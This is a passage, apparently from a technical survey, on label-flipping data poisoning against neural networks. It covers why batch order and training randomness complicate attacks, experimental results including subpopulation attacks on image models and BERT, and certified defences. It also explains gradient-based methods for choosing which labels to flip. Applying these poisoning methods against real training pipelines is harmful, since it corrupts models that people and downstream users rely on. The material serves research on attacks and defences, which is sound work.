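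Over 200 epochs, a flipped label changes 200 updates, and each change passes through a different Jacobian. The classical shortcut, the influence function, replaces these steps with one calculation at the final weights, multiplying the example's gradient by the inverse Hessian. Its usual derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training finds it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, it also approximates the step-by-step calculation after long training, even for non-convex losses. An attacker can therefore still choose a useful flip from a single set of weights, but no longer has a guarantee that it is the right one.

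### Why the order of batches matters

A small example shows how the same data can produce different weights. Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$ and two training examples with losses $\frac a2(\theta-u)^2$ and $\frac b2(\theta-v)^2$. Their curvatures are $a$ and $b$, and their minima are at $u$ and $v$. Starting from $\theta_0$ and taking one step of size $\eta$ on each example, the model ends at

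$$(1-\eta a)(1-\eta b)\theta_0+\eta a(1-\eta b)u+\eta b\,v$$

if it trains on the example with minimum $u$ first, and at

$$(1-\eta a)(1-\eta b)\theta_0+\eta a\,u+\eta b(1-\eta a)v$$

if it trains on the example with minimum $v$ first. The difference between the two results is $\eta^2ab(v-u)$. With $\eta=0.1$, $a=b=1$, $u=0$, $v=1$ and a start at 0, they are 0.10 and 0.09. Whichever example comes last counts slightly more.

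If training keeps alternating between the two examples, the weight at the end of each pass settles at about 0.526 in one order and 0.474 in the other, on either side of the combined loss's minimum at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.01, the two values are 0.503 and 0.497, and letting the rate fall slowly to zero would close the gap. For a convex model, shuffling mostly adds noise that careful training can remove. In a deep network, the same small difference can have lasting effects. If the loss had a ridge at 0.095, the results 0.09 and 0.10 would lie on opposite sides of it, and further training could lead to different minima.

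Shumailov and colleagues expand the effect of a whole epoch in powers of the learning rate $\eta$. The terms proportional to $\eta$ have the same sum whatever the order of the batches. Order first matters in the terms proportional to $\eta^2$, each of which combines the curvature of one batch with the gradient of an earlier one. An epoch of 400 batches has 79,800 such pairs, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the later terms of the expansion would not be small either, so the expansion does not show how much order matters over an epoch. An attacker inside the data loader can exploit the order-dependent terms by choosing the order of the batches.

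### The remaining obstacles, and their causes

Comparing mini-batch training with training the same network on the full data set at every step can help show which obstacles come from mini-batches. Full-batch training is possible in practice. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), an image network reached 95.70% validation accuracy with mini-batches but only 75.42% with full batches and the same settings, and later experiments tried to close the gap.

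| Obstacle | Support vector machine, trained to convergence | Deep network, full batches | Deep network, mini-batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many minima | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown starting weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown shuffles | No | No | Yes |
| Stopping before the wrong labels fit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Discrete labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Differentiating through training | No | Yes | Yes, with more steps per epoch |

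**Many minima.** Some of a deep network's minima compute the same function. For example, rearranging the units of a 128-unit hidden layer, along with their connections, gives about $4\times10^{215}$ equivalent settings of the weights. Other minima give different predictions, and a flip that does great damage at one may do little at another. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) gives a rule for the best wrong label in simpler models, but notes that for non-convex models the choice "is not clear". Training can reach different minima even without shuffling. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues held the batch order fixed and found that changing one weight early in training was enough to reach a different minimum, although they still trained with mini-batches.

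**Unknown starting weights.** The starting weights stay unknown whatever the batch size, and they may matter more than the shuffles. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports that estimates of a training example's influence vary more with the starting weights than with the make-up of the batches. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, often found the same for disagreement between clean models. But Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that after long training, varying either the starting weights or the shuffles alone produces the full variation between runs. Under either finding, removing the shuffles would leave much of the uncertainty.

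How much variation between runs matters depends on the attacker's aim. In Jordan's experiments, 36% of 60,000 runs classified one test image correctly, while accuracy on the underlying distribution of images barely varied. No labels were flipped in these runs, but they suggest that an availability attacker, who wants many errors on any inputs, can predict an attack's effect more easily than someone who wants an error on one input. Averaging over runs can also hide part of a flip's effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give an example in which removing one training point changes a model's average prediction only modestly but makes the prediction vary much more between runs.

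**Unknown shuffles.** This is the only obstacle that comes entirely from mini-batches, and even then reshuffling is optional. In the comparison of full batches and mini-batches above, repeating the same batches in the same order every epoch still gave 95.25% accuracy. An attacker who knew that order, the starting weights and every other random draw could in principle replay the victim's training. *MAGIC* (2025) describes a method of this kind for predicting how data changes affect one fixed run. Without such knowledge, training randomness causes part of the prediction error, and no better method can remove that part. A fixed-set attacker can use this kind of method on their own surrogate's run, but not on the victim's.

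Zhao and colleagues describe experiments in which deep networks eventually fitted randomly corrupted labels. A victim who stops training when validation error begins to rise may get a network that still correctly classifies many of the mislabelled examples. The flipped labels have influenced the weights throughout training, but they may not have caused the errors that the attacker calculated for a fully trained model. The attacker therefore also has to guess when training will stop. The same problem arises with full-batch training, which can also stop early.

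**Discrete labels.** A label is either flipped or not, so the attacker can't improve it in small steps by following a gradient. ALFA allows values in between, which doesn't make its solution worse because its objective is linear whenever it chooses flips. For a deep network, the $s$ in the formula for $D_t$ can also take values in between, but the slope at $s=0$ may poorly predict the effect of a complete flip, and predict the combined effect of several hundred even less well.

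**Differentiating through training.** Early gradient-based poisoning attacks avoided differentiating through the training run by using the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero at a minimum. If the loss is convex, every point with zero gradient is a global minimum, and *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) notes that earlier attacks had covered only learners with convex losses. According to *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021), the number of operations in the calculation also grows with the cube of the number of weights, reaching the order of $10^{18}$ for a million weights.

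The alternative is to differentiate through the training steps. Working forwards with the formula for $D_t$ needs little memory, because the attacker can discard each step after using it, but each of CIFAR-10's 450,000 candidate flips needs its own $D_t$. Working backwards from the final model gives the slopes for all the candidates at once, but in its basic form requires a record of the weights at every step. For a network with a million weights, at four bytes each, storing the weights for all 39,000 updates of the CIFAR-10 set-up described earlier would take 156 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results. Two hundred full-batch steps would need only 0.8 gigabytes, though a network trained that way would probably need more epochs. Mini-batches therefore account for much of the memory use but little of the computing time, since each full-batch step has to process all 50,000 images.

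## What fixed label flips do to deep networks in experiments

Suya and colleagues ran into several of these obstacles when they tried their attack on neural networks. They trained a three-layer network on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, and the attacker tried to make it classify 1s as 7s. Their baseline attack labeled randomly chosen images of 1s as 7s.

Even this baseline gave very different results from run to run. Each setting was run four times at a poisoning ratio of 0.5. Error rates on the 1s varied widely between runs with the same starting weights and batch size, which differed only in how training grouped and ordered the data. They also varied widely between runs with the same batch size but different starting weights.

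The ratio may explain part of this. If 0.5 means one poisoned image for every two clean ones, there are almost as many 1s labelled 7 as 1s labelled correctly, because 1s make up about half the clean images. With the two labels nearly tied, small random variations in training could decide which one the network learns for 1s.

To compare attacks reliably, Suya and colleagues then trained on the whole data set at every step and started every run from the same weights. Their optimised attack could add any input with any label, but it still failed. The largest loss gap between the poisoned model and the target model shrank as intended, but accuracy on the 1s fell by less than 2%, even when the poison was 55% of the size of the clean set. They do not know why, but suspect a mismatch between the attacker's aim and the loss. The attack may have closed the gap on inputs that look nothing like real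 digits.

The attack beat random flips by a wide margin once they restricted its choices. They split the data in half, trained on one half and let the attacker add only images of the target class from the other half, each with the wrong label. (The paper describes these candidates as 7s labelled 1, which contradicts its stated target and is probably a mistake.) This restriction makes it a label-flipping attack with injected flips, since the optimisation only decides which mislabelled images to add. So calculated flips can beat random ones on a non-convex model, at least when the attacker knows the starting weights and training doesn't use mini-batches.

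When the attacker did not know the victim's starting weights, the attack still did better than random flips over ten different starts, but it was weaker than when the attacker knew them, and its results varied a lot. The victim still trained without mini-batches, so these trials don't test how well chosen flips work when the data is shuffled. The FALFA results on tabular data are better evidence on that point. On convolutional networks, even the restricted attack gave erratic accuracy while the loss converged smoothly.

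### Wrong labels scattered at random

An attacker who flips labels at random does not need to predict anything about training. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced all the training labels with random ones. Standard networks still fitted the training set easily, but they did no better than chance on the test set. Wrong labels can therefore ruin a deep network's test accuracy, but this experiment corresponds to an attacker who can change any number of labels.

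Networks can also tolerate a lot of label noise if enough correct labels remain. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* that a network kept its test accuracy on MNIST above 90% with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. A hundred labels drawn evenly from ten classes give each class about ten, so the correct class has about 11 and every other class has about 10. The correct label is still slightly more common than any other, and a network can learn it with enough data.

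Memorised wrong labels have unpredictable effects on new images. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images with the same random labels, using mini-batches of 128 and different starting weights. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, each network became more confident during training, but the networks increasingly disagreed with one another. Across different starting weights, the predictions for test images were spread evenly over the classes. By contrast, networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on test images too.

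An attacker who relies on memorisation alone therefore can't predict which new images the victim will get wrong. However, these networks were trained on no meaningful labels, and a few flips among many correct labels may have more consistent effects, especially if the flipped images resemble one another.

Attri and Guth also measured how long memorisation takes. With a fixed batch size, the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy on $n$ examples was close to

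$$t_{95}(n)=a+\frac{b}{n},$$

where $a$ was 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones, and $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 for both. For all 50,000 images, that is about 12 epochs with true labels and 36 with random ones. With only 3,125 images, it is about 34 and 59. The gap gives a rough idea of how much a victim could gain by stopping early, though a data set that mixes correct and flipped labels need not follow either curve.

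Networks memorise random labels in fewer epochs when the data set is larger, which is surprising because one random label contains no information about another. The effect also appeared when the images were random pixels, so it doesn't depend on features that natural images share. Attri and Guth do not identify the cause.

A network that has fitted wrong labels may still contain useful information about the images. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that networks trained on completely random labels still learned useful features when training included altered copies of each image (data augmentation). Only the very last layers fitted the random labels. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) investigates whether some inner layers generalise to the true labels much better than the network's output does. If this holds after a label-flipping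 attack, a defender might repair much of the damage by retraining the last layers on a small trusted set.

Some reports of severe damage from random flips need checking. In *Evaluating Label Flipping Attack in Deep Learning-Based NIDS*, Mohammadian, Lashkari and Ghorbani (2023) studied a neural network that detects intrusions in computer traffic. Its accuracy on one data set was 88.1%, 58.5% and 29.2% when 10%, 40% and 70% of labels were flipped. These figures are almost the same as its clean accuracy of 97.7% multiplied by the share of labels left unflipped, which gives 87.9%, 58.6% and 29.3%.

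This is what an undamaged network would score if the same share of the test labels were also wrong. A network that had memorised the flips could produce a similar pattern, but this one has only about 89,000 weights and the data set has 2.8 million records. Mohammadian and colleagues describe flipping only training labels, so it is an inference that test labels were flipped too. Still, the close match makes the study weak evidence that the flips damaged the network.

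Tolerance to flipped labels also differs between classical models. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) randomly flipped 20% of 8,000 MNIST labels. Logistic regression lost 7.1 percentage points of test accuracy and a linear SVM lost 5.0, but a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost only 0.8. They ran each test with one random seed and did not include a deep network.

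### Flips concentrated on one group

The same number of flips can do much more harm when they all fall on similar inputs. Dey and Islam use a budget of 1,500 flips. Spread evenly over CIFAR-10, these flips change 150 of the 5,000 labels in each class, with about 17 going to each wrong class. If the attacker instead makes all 1,500 flips within a group of 2,000 images that look alike, only 500 images in the group keep the right label. If the flipped images all get the same wrong label, the network can learn that pattern and apply it to new images.

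Jagielski and colleagues look for suitable groups automatically. The attacker trains a surrogate model on separate data and records the values in its last hidden layer for each input. The attacker then compresses these values to a few dimensions and sorts the inputs into 100 clusters. To attack a cluster, the attacker injects examples of it that all have the same wrong label, chosen because it has the highest loss. The attacker doesn't calculate which examples to flip.

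The table shows the average rise in error across the ten worst-hit groups as the number of injected flips grows from half to twice the group's size.

| Victim model | Clean accuracy | Half the group's size | Equal to it | Twice it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network, trained from scratch | 80.3% | 13.6 points | 29.7 | 41.8 |
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, pretrained, all layers retrained | 86.3% | 20.6 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
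| BERT on film reviews, last layers retrained | 88.9% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| BERT on film reviews, all blocks retrained | 91.3% | 2.4 | 8.0 | 20.6 |

The large image network VGG-16 and the language model BERT both did worse under attack when more of their layers could change during training. VGG-16 also did worse than the much smaller image network. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models learn decision boundaries more specific to each group. But VGG-16 and the smaller network also differ in pretraining and architecture, so size alone may not explain the gap between them.

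In the paper's best-known result, 126 injected flips, about 0.5% of the 25,000 training images, led to a 74% error on one CIFAR-10 group, the worst group for the pretrained VGG-16. For the small network trained from scratch, the worst group's error rose by 34.8 points with as many flips as group members and by 53.5 points with twice as many. A group of 125 training images would have only about 50 images in the test set, so the result for the worst of 100 groups partly reflects chance. The averages over ten groups are still large. For both image networks, collateral damage averaged about 1.4 points across the five worst-hit groups when the number of flips equalled the group's size.

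Jagielski and colleagues' attack did more damage when they formed the groups from the network's last layer than from raw pixels, with the five worst-hit groups losing an average of 32.7 points rather than 18.7. Knowing the victim's architecture also helped. When they formed the groups with a different network, ResNet-50, damage to the five worst-hit groups on VGG-16 fell from 61.6 to 15.7 points. The damage stayed at about 16 points whether they injected half as many flips as group members or twice as many. They conclude that the attacker does not need to know the architecture, but the damage barely changed with a fourfold increase in poison, and this needs further study.

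Flipping more labels sometimes did less damage. In the income-data attack described earlier, which grouped people by education, race and gender, doubling the number of flips reduced the highest damage to any group from 46.7 points to 25.0. Jagielski and colleagues attribute such reversals to non-convex training, and note that damage always rose with the number of flips in their convex models.

They also tested whether adjusting the pixels of mislabelled face photographs does more damage than flipping the labels alone. They computed the adjustments either with influence functions or with a faster method based on a single gradient step. The first victim model trained only its last layer, which makes the problem convex. With as many poisoned points as group members, plain flips raised the error by 8.4 points, the gradient method by 15.5 and influence functions by 38.6. When the victim retrained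 all its layers, plain flips raised the error by 23.5 points and the gradient method by only 18.2. Influence functions would have taken more than a day per attack.

This experiment optimised images rather than the choice of labels, but it illustrates the problem with applying older methods to deep networks. Retraining all the layers made plain label flips more harmful and the optimisation less useful.

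Some groups are much harder to attack than others. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) studied this in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, using linear classifiers and attackers who could choose both inputs and labels. In line with the bound of Suya and colleagues, an attack needed fewer poisoned points when a model that misclassifies the group had close to the same loss on the clean data as the clean model. When the two classes overlapped a lot, almost every group was easy to attack. When the classes were well separated, the group's position mattered more. The difference in loss between the two models could also help an attacker choose a group to target in a deep network, but Rose and colleagues did not test this.

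Suya and colleagues found that random label flips gradually lost their effect as the target group grew, and were much less effective when the target was the whole population.

Defences that discard suspicious training examples gave uneven results. Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM, which removes examples with high loss, and SEVER, which removes examples that pull the gradients in unusual directions. On one group of faces, TRIM eliminated the attack's 48 points of damage and SEVER reduced it to 17. On another, the damage was 24 points without a defence, 26 with TRIM and 18 with SEVER. A third method, activation clustering, found all the injected examples in one test, but it discarded 25.7% of the training data and reduced the damage only from 22.2 to 18.8 points.

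A learner that decides each group's label only from that group's training examples cannot tell which labels are genuine if an attacker injects as many wrong ones as there are right ones. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, for $n$ examples divided into $k$ separate groups, some attack with at most $n/k$ injected points leaves such a learner with less than an even chance of returning the clean model. Real networks also learn from other groups, and none of the attacked groups fell to 0% accuracy. The theorem also does not cover defenders who check labels by hand or keep a trusted validation set for the groups they care about.

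### A rare class and its baseline

Overall accuracy can hide an attack on a rare class. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small convolutional network to recognise six kinds of vehicle from street recordings. He relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars, which is 0.5% of the data set. The network then classified an average of 95.7% of test trucks as cars over three runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

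The attack is more concentrated than the 0.5% figure suggests. The training set has only about 182 trucks, so 48 flips change the labels of about 26% of them. Trucks make up 2.7% of the data and cars 84.4%, so a program that always answered "car" would score 84.4%, just 3.2 points below the trained network.

The unchanged accuracy is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. According to Dahme, the clean network classified about 0% of trucks as cars. If it recognised nearly all trucks correctly, misclassifying 95.7% of them after the attack should lower overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, since trucks make up 2.7% of the data, but the reported drop is zero. Other classes might have improved by the same amount, or the clean network might have mistaken trucks for something else, such as buses. The 0% may also be wrong, and the clean network may already have classified many trucks as cars.

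The study's other results do not resolve this. Flipping 96 labels instead of 48 gave a similar error rate of 94.9%. The study reports flipping 192 truck labels in its largest attack, but the training set contains fewer trucks than that. One reported error rate, 94.87%, equals 37 out of 39, so the test set probably has only 39 trucks. The study would be more convincing if it reported the clean network's predictions for those trucks in each run and included a comparison with 48 flips spread over all classes.

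Dahme argues that defenders should check the error rate for each class, because an attack that affects only one class can't lower overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the test data. This argument doesn't depend on the numbers above. Dahme also proposes cryptographic signatures on the label files, which would reveal changes made after signing but not wrong labels supplied by an annotator before then.

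### Guarantees against any choice of flips

Experiments can only test particular attacks, whereas a certificate proves that no attack using up to a stated number of label flips can change the model's answer on a given test input. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such certificates for deep networks by ensuring that each label influences only one vote.

Their method first learns image features from the whole training set without using any labels. It then sorts the images by their pixel values, divides them into $k$ partitions and trains a separate classifier on the labels in each. The final answer is the class with the most votes. Changing one label can alter only one classifier, and at worst moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the answer is safe against

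$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

flips, where the indicator accounts for the rule that breaks ties. With 1,000 classifiers, a result of 850 votes to 50 survives any 399 flips.

The argument requires each classifier to be a fixed function of its training data, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training and fix the random seed, which determines the starting weights and every shuffle. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows all of these.

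| Data set | Partitions | Accuracy without attack | Flips certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 |

With $k$ partitions, the certificate can never exceed $k/2$ flips, so adding partitions raises this limit but leaves fewer labels for each classifier. The best CIFAR-10 result covers 0.8% of the labels, well below the 3% that Dey and Islam allow their attacker. A version specialised for telling MNIST 1s from 7s certified 95.5% of test images against 5,952 flips out of 13,007 labels. Features learned without labels probably separate these two digits so well that each classifier needs very few labels.

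These certificates assume that the attacker neither alters nor adds images, so they don't cover the attack of Jagielski and colleagues, which injects examples. Levine and Feizi use a version without shared features for injected or deleted examples. On CIFAR-10, it certifies half the test images against only nine such changes, with a clean accuracy of 70.2%.

The voting argument is also pessimistic, because it assumes that a single flip can always change a classifier's answer. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues calculate how many flips it takes for infinitely wide networks. Training such a network is equivalent to fitting an SVM or a regression that measures the similarity between inputs with the neural tangent kernel $Q$, which compares how the network's output for each input changes with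 the weights. There is therefore a single best fit, as in the older methods, and the starting weights and batch order no longer matter.

If the SVM's regularisation is strong enough, every training example also gets the same weight whatever its label. For two classes, the prediction for a test input $t$ is then the sign of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde y_i\,Q(t,x_i).$$

Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term, so the attacker does best to flip the labels with the largest terms supporting the current answer. Suppose the terms are 4, 3, 3, 2 and −3, which add up to 9. Flipping the label for the 4 lowers the sum to 1, and also flipping the label for a 3 lowers it to −5, so the answer is safe against one flip but not two. This certificate is exact, and the calculation also identifies the best labels for the attacker to flip.

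A single model of this kind still had some certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while Levine and Feizi's method certified nothing beyond 500. With a regression loss, combining ten partitions with knowledge of each classifier gave a median certificate of 219 flips, and using 1,000 partitions gave 173. Both medians are below the 392 that Levine and Feizi reported, even though Mohgaonkar and colleagues count only correctly classified images, which tends to raise the median. The two papers use different classifiers, so these figures can't be used to judge which certification method is better.

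The exact certificates apply to a much simpler setting than ordinary deep learning. On CIFAR-10, the certified network takes features from a trusted, already trained model and has one hidden layer without a nonlinear activation, so it computes a linear function of those features. For a network of finite width $w$, the output can differ from the infinite-width result by order $\ln w/\sqrt w$. Another approach bounds how far flipped labels could move a finite network's weights during training. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, those bounds become too loose to be useful after a few training iterations, especially with more than two classes.

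## Choosing flips by differentiating through an approximation of training

An attacker who can't retrain a network for every candidate flip can instead calculate how fast the victim's final error would change as a label moves from the right class towards a wrong one. The exact rate depends on the whole training run, so in practice the attacker replaces the run with something shorter or simpler.

### Tracing a short run backwards

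Working backwards through a training run normally requires storing the weights at every step. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues avoided this in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* by using a method others had developed for tuning a learning algorithm's settings.

The attacker trains a surrogate for a limited number of steps $T$ and keeps only the final weights. They compute how the loss on a validation set changes with those weights, then undo the training steps from last to first by adding back the gradient that each step subtracted. At each recovered set of weights, they work out how the poisoned example affected that step and how later steps carried the effect forward. Adding up these effects gives the slope of the validation loss with respect to the poisoned example. The attacker uses this slope to adjust the example, then trains the surrogate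 again and repeats.

The backward pass takes time proportional to $T$ and needs memory for only a few copies of the weights. For a network with a million weights, this is roughly 12 megabytes, compared with 156 gigabytes for a stored record of the long CIFAR-10 run. The older method, which solves for the slope at an exact minimum, needs memory proportional to the square of the number of weights, or 4 terabytes for the same network.

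The published algorithm reverses training only approximately, because it undoes each step using the gradient at the weights after the step, whereas training used the gradient at the weights before it. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, one step forward and one step back multiply the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta^2\lambda^2$. With $\eta=0.1$, reversing 200 steps recovers only 13% of the starting distance when $\lambda=1$, but nearly all of it when $\lambda=0.01$.

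Stopping early is probably the bigger problem. Muñoz-González and colleagues used between 60 and 200 steps, each computed on the full training set. In the CIFAR-10 set-up with 196 updates per epoch, 200 mini-batch steps cover about one epoch, long before a network has memorised many wrong labels. The attacker can trace a mini-batch run backwards because they know how their own surrogate's data was shuffled, but a short trace leaves out the effects of later training.

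The attack copies a training example, gives the copy a wrong label, and then adjusts only the input. On a spam data set with 100 training emails, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and that of a network with ten hidden units to 25%. On MNIST, 60 poisoned digits among 1,000 clean ones almost doubled the error of a linear classifier and did far more harm than random label flips.

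The attack was much less effective against a deeper network. In a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights, ten optimised digits among 1,000 raised the error slightly, but not significantly. Random flips had no substantial effect either. The same number of optimised digits raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% for random flips. Digits optimised against the linear classifier had no effect on the convolutional network.

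### The slope of a label

The same backward trace can score label changes. Let $a_t$ be the rate at which the attacker's final score $S$ changes with the weights at step $t$. It starts at $a_T=\nabla_\theta S(\theta_T)$, and each step backwards gives $a_t=(I-\eta H_t)\,a_{t+1}$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss. The slope for moving example $k$ from class $y$ to class $c$ is then

$$G_{k,c}=-\sum_{t:\,k\in B_t}\frac{\eta}{|B_t|}\;a_{t+1}^\top\,\nabla_\theta\big[z_y(x_k;\theta_t)-z_c(x_k;\theta_t)\big].$$

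Each term measures how much the new label's effect on the weights at step $t$ would raise the final score. One backward pass computes all 450,000 values for CIFAR-10.

Freezing every layer except the last gives an approximation that needs less computation. Training the last layer alone is a convex problem, so an influence function can estimate each flip's effect from a single set of weights. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes attacks of this kind, which aim to change the prediction for one test image. The attacker ranks the training labels by estimated influence and flips them in order until the prediction changes. On MNIST, the researchers also tried ranking by distance from the test image in the network's feature space. They called the attacks quite straightforward, cited a "dearth" of work on label flips against deep networks, and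 expected stronger attacks to be possible.

However, results from frozen layers are a poor guide when the victim trains the whole network. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments on face images, plain label flips did almost three times as much damage when every layer was trained.

### Soft labels and rounding

To follow a slope, the attacker needs labels that can change gradually. A soft label gives the correct class a weight of $1-s$ and a wrong class a weight of $s$. In projected gradient ascent, the attacker raises the values of $s$ with the steepest slopes, then moves them all back to the nearest point where each lies between 0 and 1 and their sum is within the flipping budget. *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* (Zhao, An and colleagues, 2017) used this method to choose label changes without full knowledge of the victim's model. According to Goldblum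 and colleagues, the attack worked against several kinds of linear model.

The starting point matters even for a very simple model. In the six-point example from earlier, we define the attacker's score as the average squared error on test inputs spread evenly between $-6$ and $6$, which equals $12w^2+b^2-6w+1$ for this model. The table compares the slope at the clean labels with the effect of a complete flip.

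| Label moved | Slope at $s=0$ | Change after a complete flip |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.067 | +0.378 |
| −2 | −0.027 | +0.138 |
| −1 or 1 | −0.013 | +0.111 |
| 3 | −0.040 | +0.191 |
| 4 | −0.053 | +0.271 |

Every slope is negative, so an attacker who starts from the clean labels would flip none of them. The slopes also rank the candidates in exactly the wrong order. The clean model has $w=0.267$, slightly above the value of 0.25 that minimises the test loss, so a tiny label corruption improves it. A well-trained network may be in a similar position, because its test loss is already low and the effect of a small label change is a poor guide to the effect of a large one.

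Starting with labels partly flipped fixes the problem in this example. If $s=0.1$ for all six points, $w$ falls to 0.213, every slope becomes positive, and the slope for $-5$ is the steepest.

The attacker must turn the soft labels into ordinary ones. In the six-point example, this need not weaken the attack. The fitted line depends linearly on the labels and the test loss is convex, so the highest loss within a whole-number budget occurs where each label is either completely flipped or unchanged. This isn't guaranteed for a deep network. For example, if gradient ascent spreads a budget of 1,500 flips evenly over 50,000 images, each image gets a value of $s=0.03$. All the values are tied, so choosing the 1,500 largest amounts to flipping labels at random.

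Flipping each label with probability $s$ rounds more faithfully. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so at any fixed weights the gradient averaged over draws equals the gradient with the fractional labels. But the weights depend on the actual flips, so different draws can produce different models. The number of flips also varies, with a standard deviation of about 38 in this example, so some draws would exceed the budget.

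A high loss under soft labels may not mean more errors, because a network that exactly fits a label with weights of 0.97 on the correct class and 0.03 on another still predicts the correct class. To find out whether the attack works, the attacker therefore has to retrain on the rounded labels and compare the result with that of the same number of random flips.

In *BadLabel* (2024), the attacker optimises an array of scores instead of the labels themselves. The attacker updates the scores over several epochs of training, then uses the final scores to decide which labels to flip and to which class. The resulting labels seriously degraded the performance of deep networks, even those trained with methods designed to tolerate label noise.

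### One threshold for the whole data set

Soft labels still give the attacker a separate variable for every example. In *Rethinking Label Flipping Attack*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) replace these variables with a single threshold. Their method, Sample Thresholding, does this by rewriting the choice of which labels to flip as a minimax problem.

A general fact about sums makes such a replacement possible. For any numbers $g_1,\dots,g_n$, the sum of the $m$ largest equals

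$$\min_{\tau}\Big[m\tau+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,g_i-\tau)\Big].$$

For the numbers 5, 4, 2 and 1 with $m=2$, the expression at $\tau=3$ is $6+2+1=9$, which is the sum of the two largest numbers, $5+4$. It is 10 at $\tau=1$ and 9.5 at $\tau=4.5$. Any threshold between 2 and 4 gives the minimum and separates the two largest numbers from the rest.

ALFA's search for labels that a new model can fit well shows where the minimax form comes from. Let $g_i(\theta)$ be the amount by which the objective falls when the attacker flips label $i$, using the best wrong class if there are several. For a budget of exactly $m$ flips, the attacker wants the $m$ largest values. If $F(\theta)$ is the objective with no flips, the joint search over weights and flips becomes

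$$\min_\theta\max_\tau\Big[F(\theta)-m\tau-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,g_i(\theta)-\tau\big)\Big].$$

The attacker no longer has to choose among combinations of examples. The attacker alternates between updating the weights and updating the threshold, and at the end flips the labels whose $g_i$ exceeds $\tau$.

This form suits mini-batch training because the last term is a sum over examples, which a random batch can estimate. The threshold should rise when more than $m$ examples exceed it and fall when fewer do. With a 3% budget and batches of 256, about 7.7 examples per batch should exceed the threshold. This count has a standard deviation of 2.7, so the threshold has to move slowly. Ranking examples within each batch would be worse because it would select 3% of every batch, even when one batch contained much better candidates than another.

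The memory saving is small, because 50,000 separate variables take up about 0.2 megabytes, far less than the network itself. The practical gain is that the attacker doesn't have to pass through the whole data set each time the selection changes.

The other difficulties remain when a threshold replaces the individual choices. The objective is still non-convex in the weights, so alternating updates may converge to a poor set of flips or fail to converge. ALFA's objective is still only a stand-in for test error, and the final values of $g_i$ come from the surrogate.

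Xu and colleagues therefore also analyse how far a surrogate can stand in for the victim. A simple inequality shows what kind of assumption a guarantee needs. If the poisoned surrogate $f_s$ and the poisoned victim $f_v$ disagree on a share $\delta$ of clean inputs, their error rates on those inputs can differ by at most $\delta$:

$$\big|\Pr[f_v(x)\neq y]-\Pr[f_s(x)\neq y]\big|\le\Pr[f_v(x)\neq f_s(x)]=\delta .$$

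Disagreement must be small on new inputs. Agreement on the training set is not enough, as Attri and Guth's networks with random labels showed. The bound can also be too pessimistic, because two models can make different mistakes and still have the same overall error.

### Poisoned images against fixed label flips

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu treat data poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker moves first and the victim responds. The attacker chooses data to raise the validation loss, and the victim then fits a model to the clean and poisoned data together. To choose well, the attacker has to work out how the poisoned data will change the victim's weights.

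Their attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), estimates this response with a formula like the influence function, evaluated at the surrogate's current weights. It solves the resulting equations by successive approximation, repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector. Automatic differentiation computes these products efficiently, so TGDA never builds or inverts the full Hessian. The attacker normally updates the poison once for every 20 updates of the surrogate.

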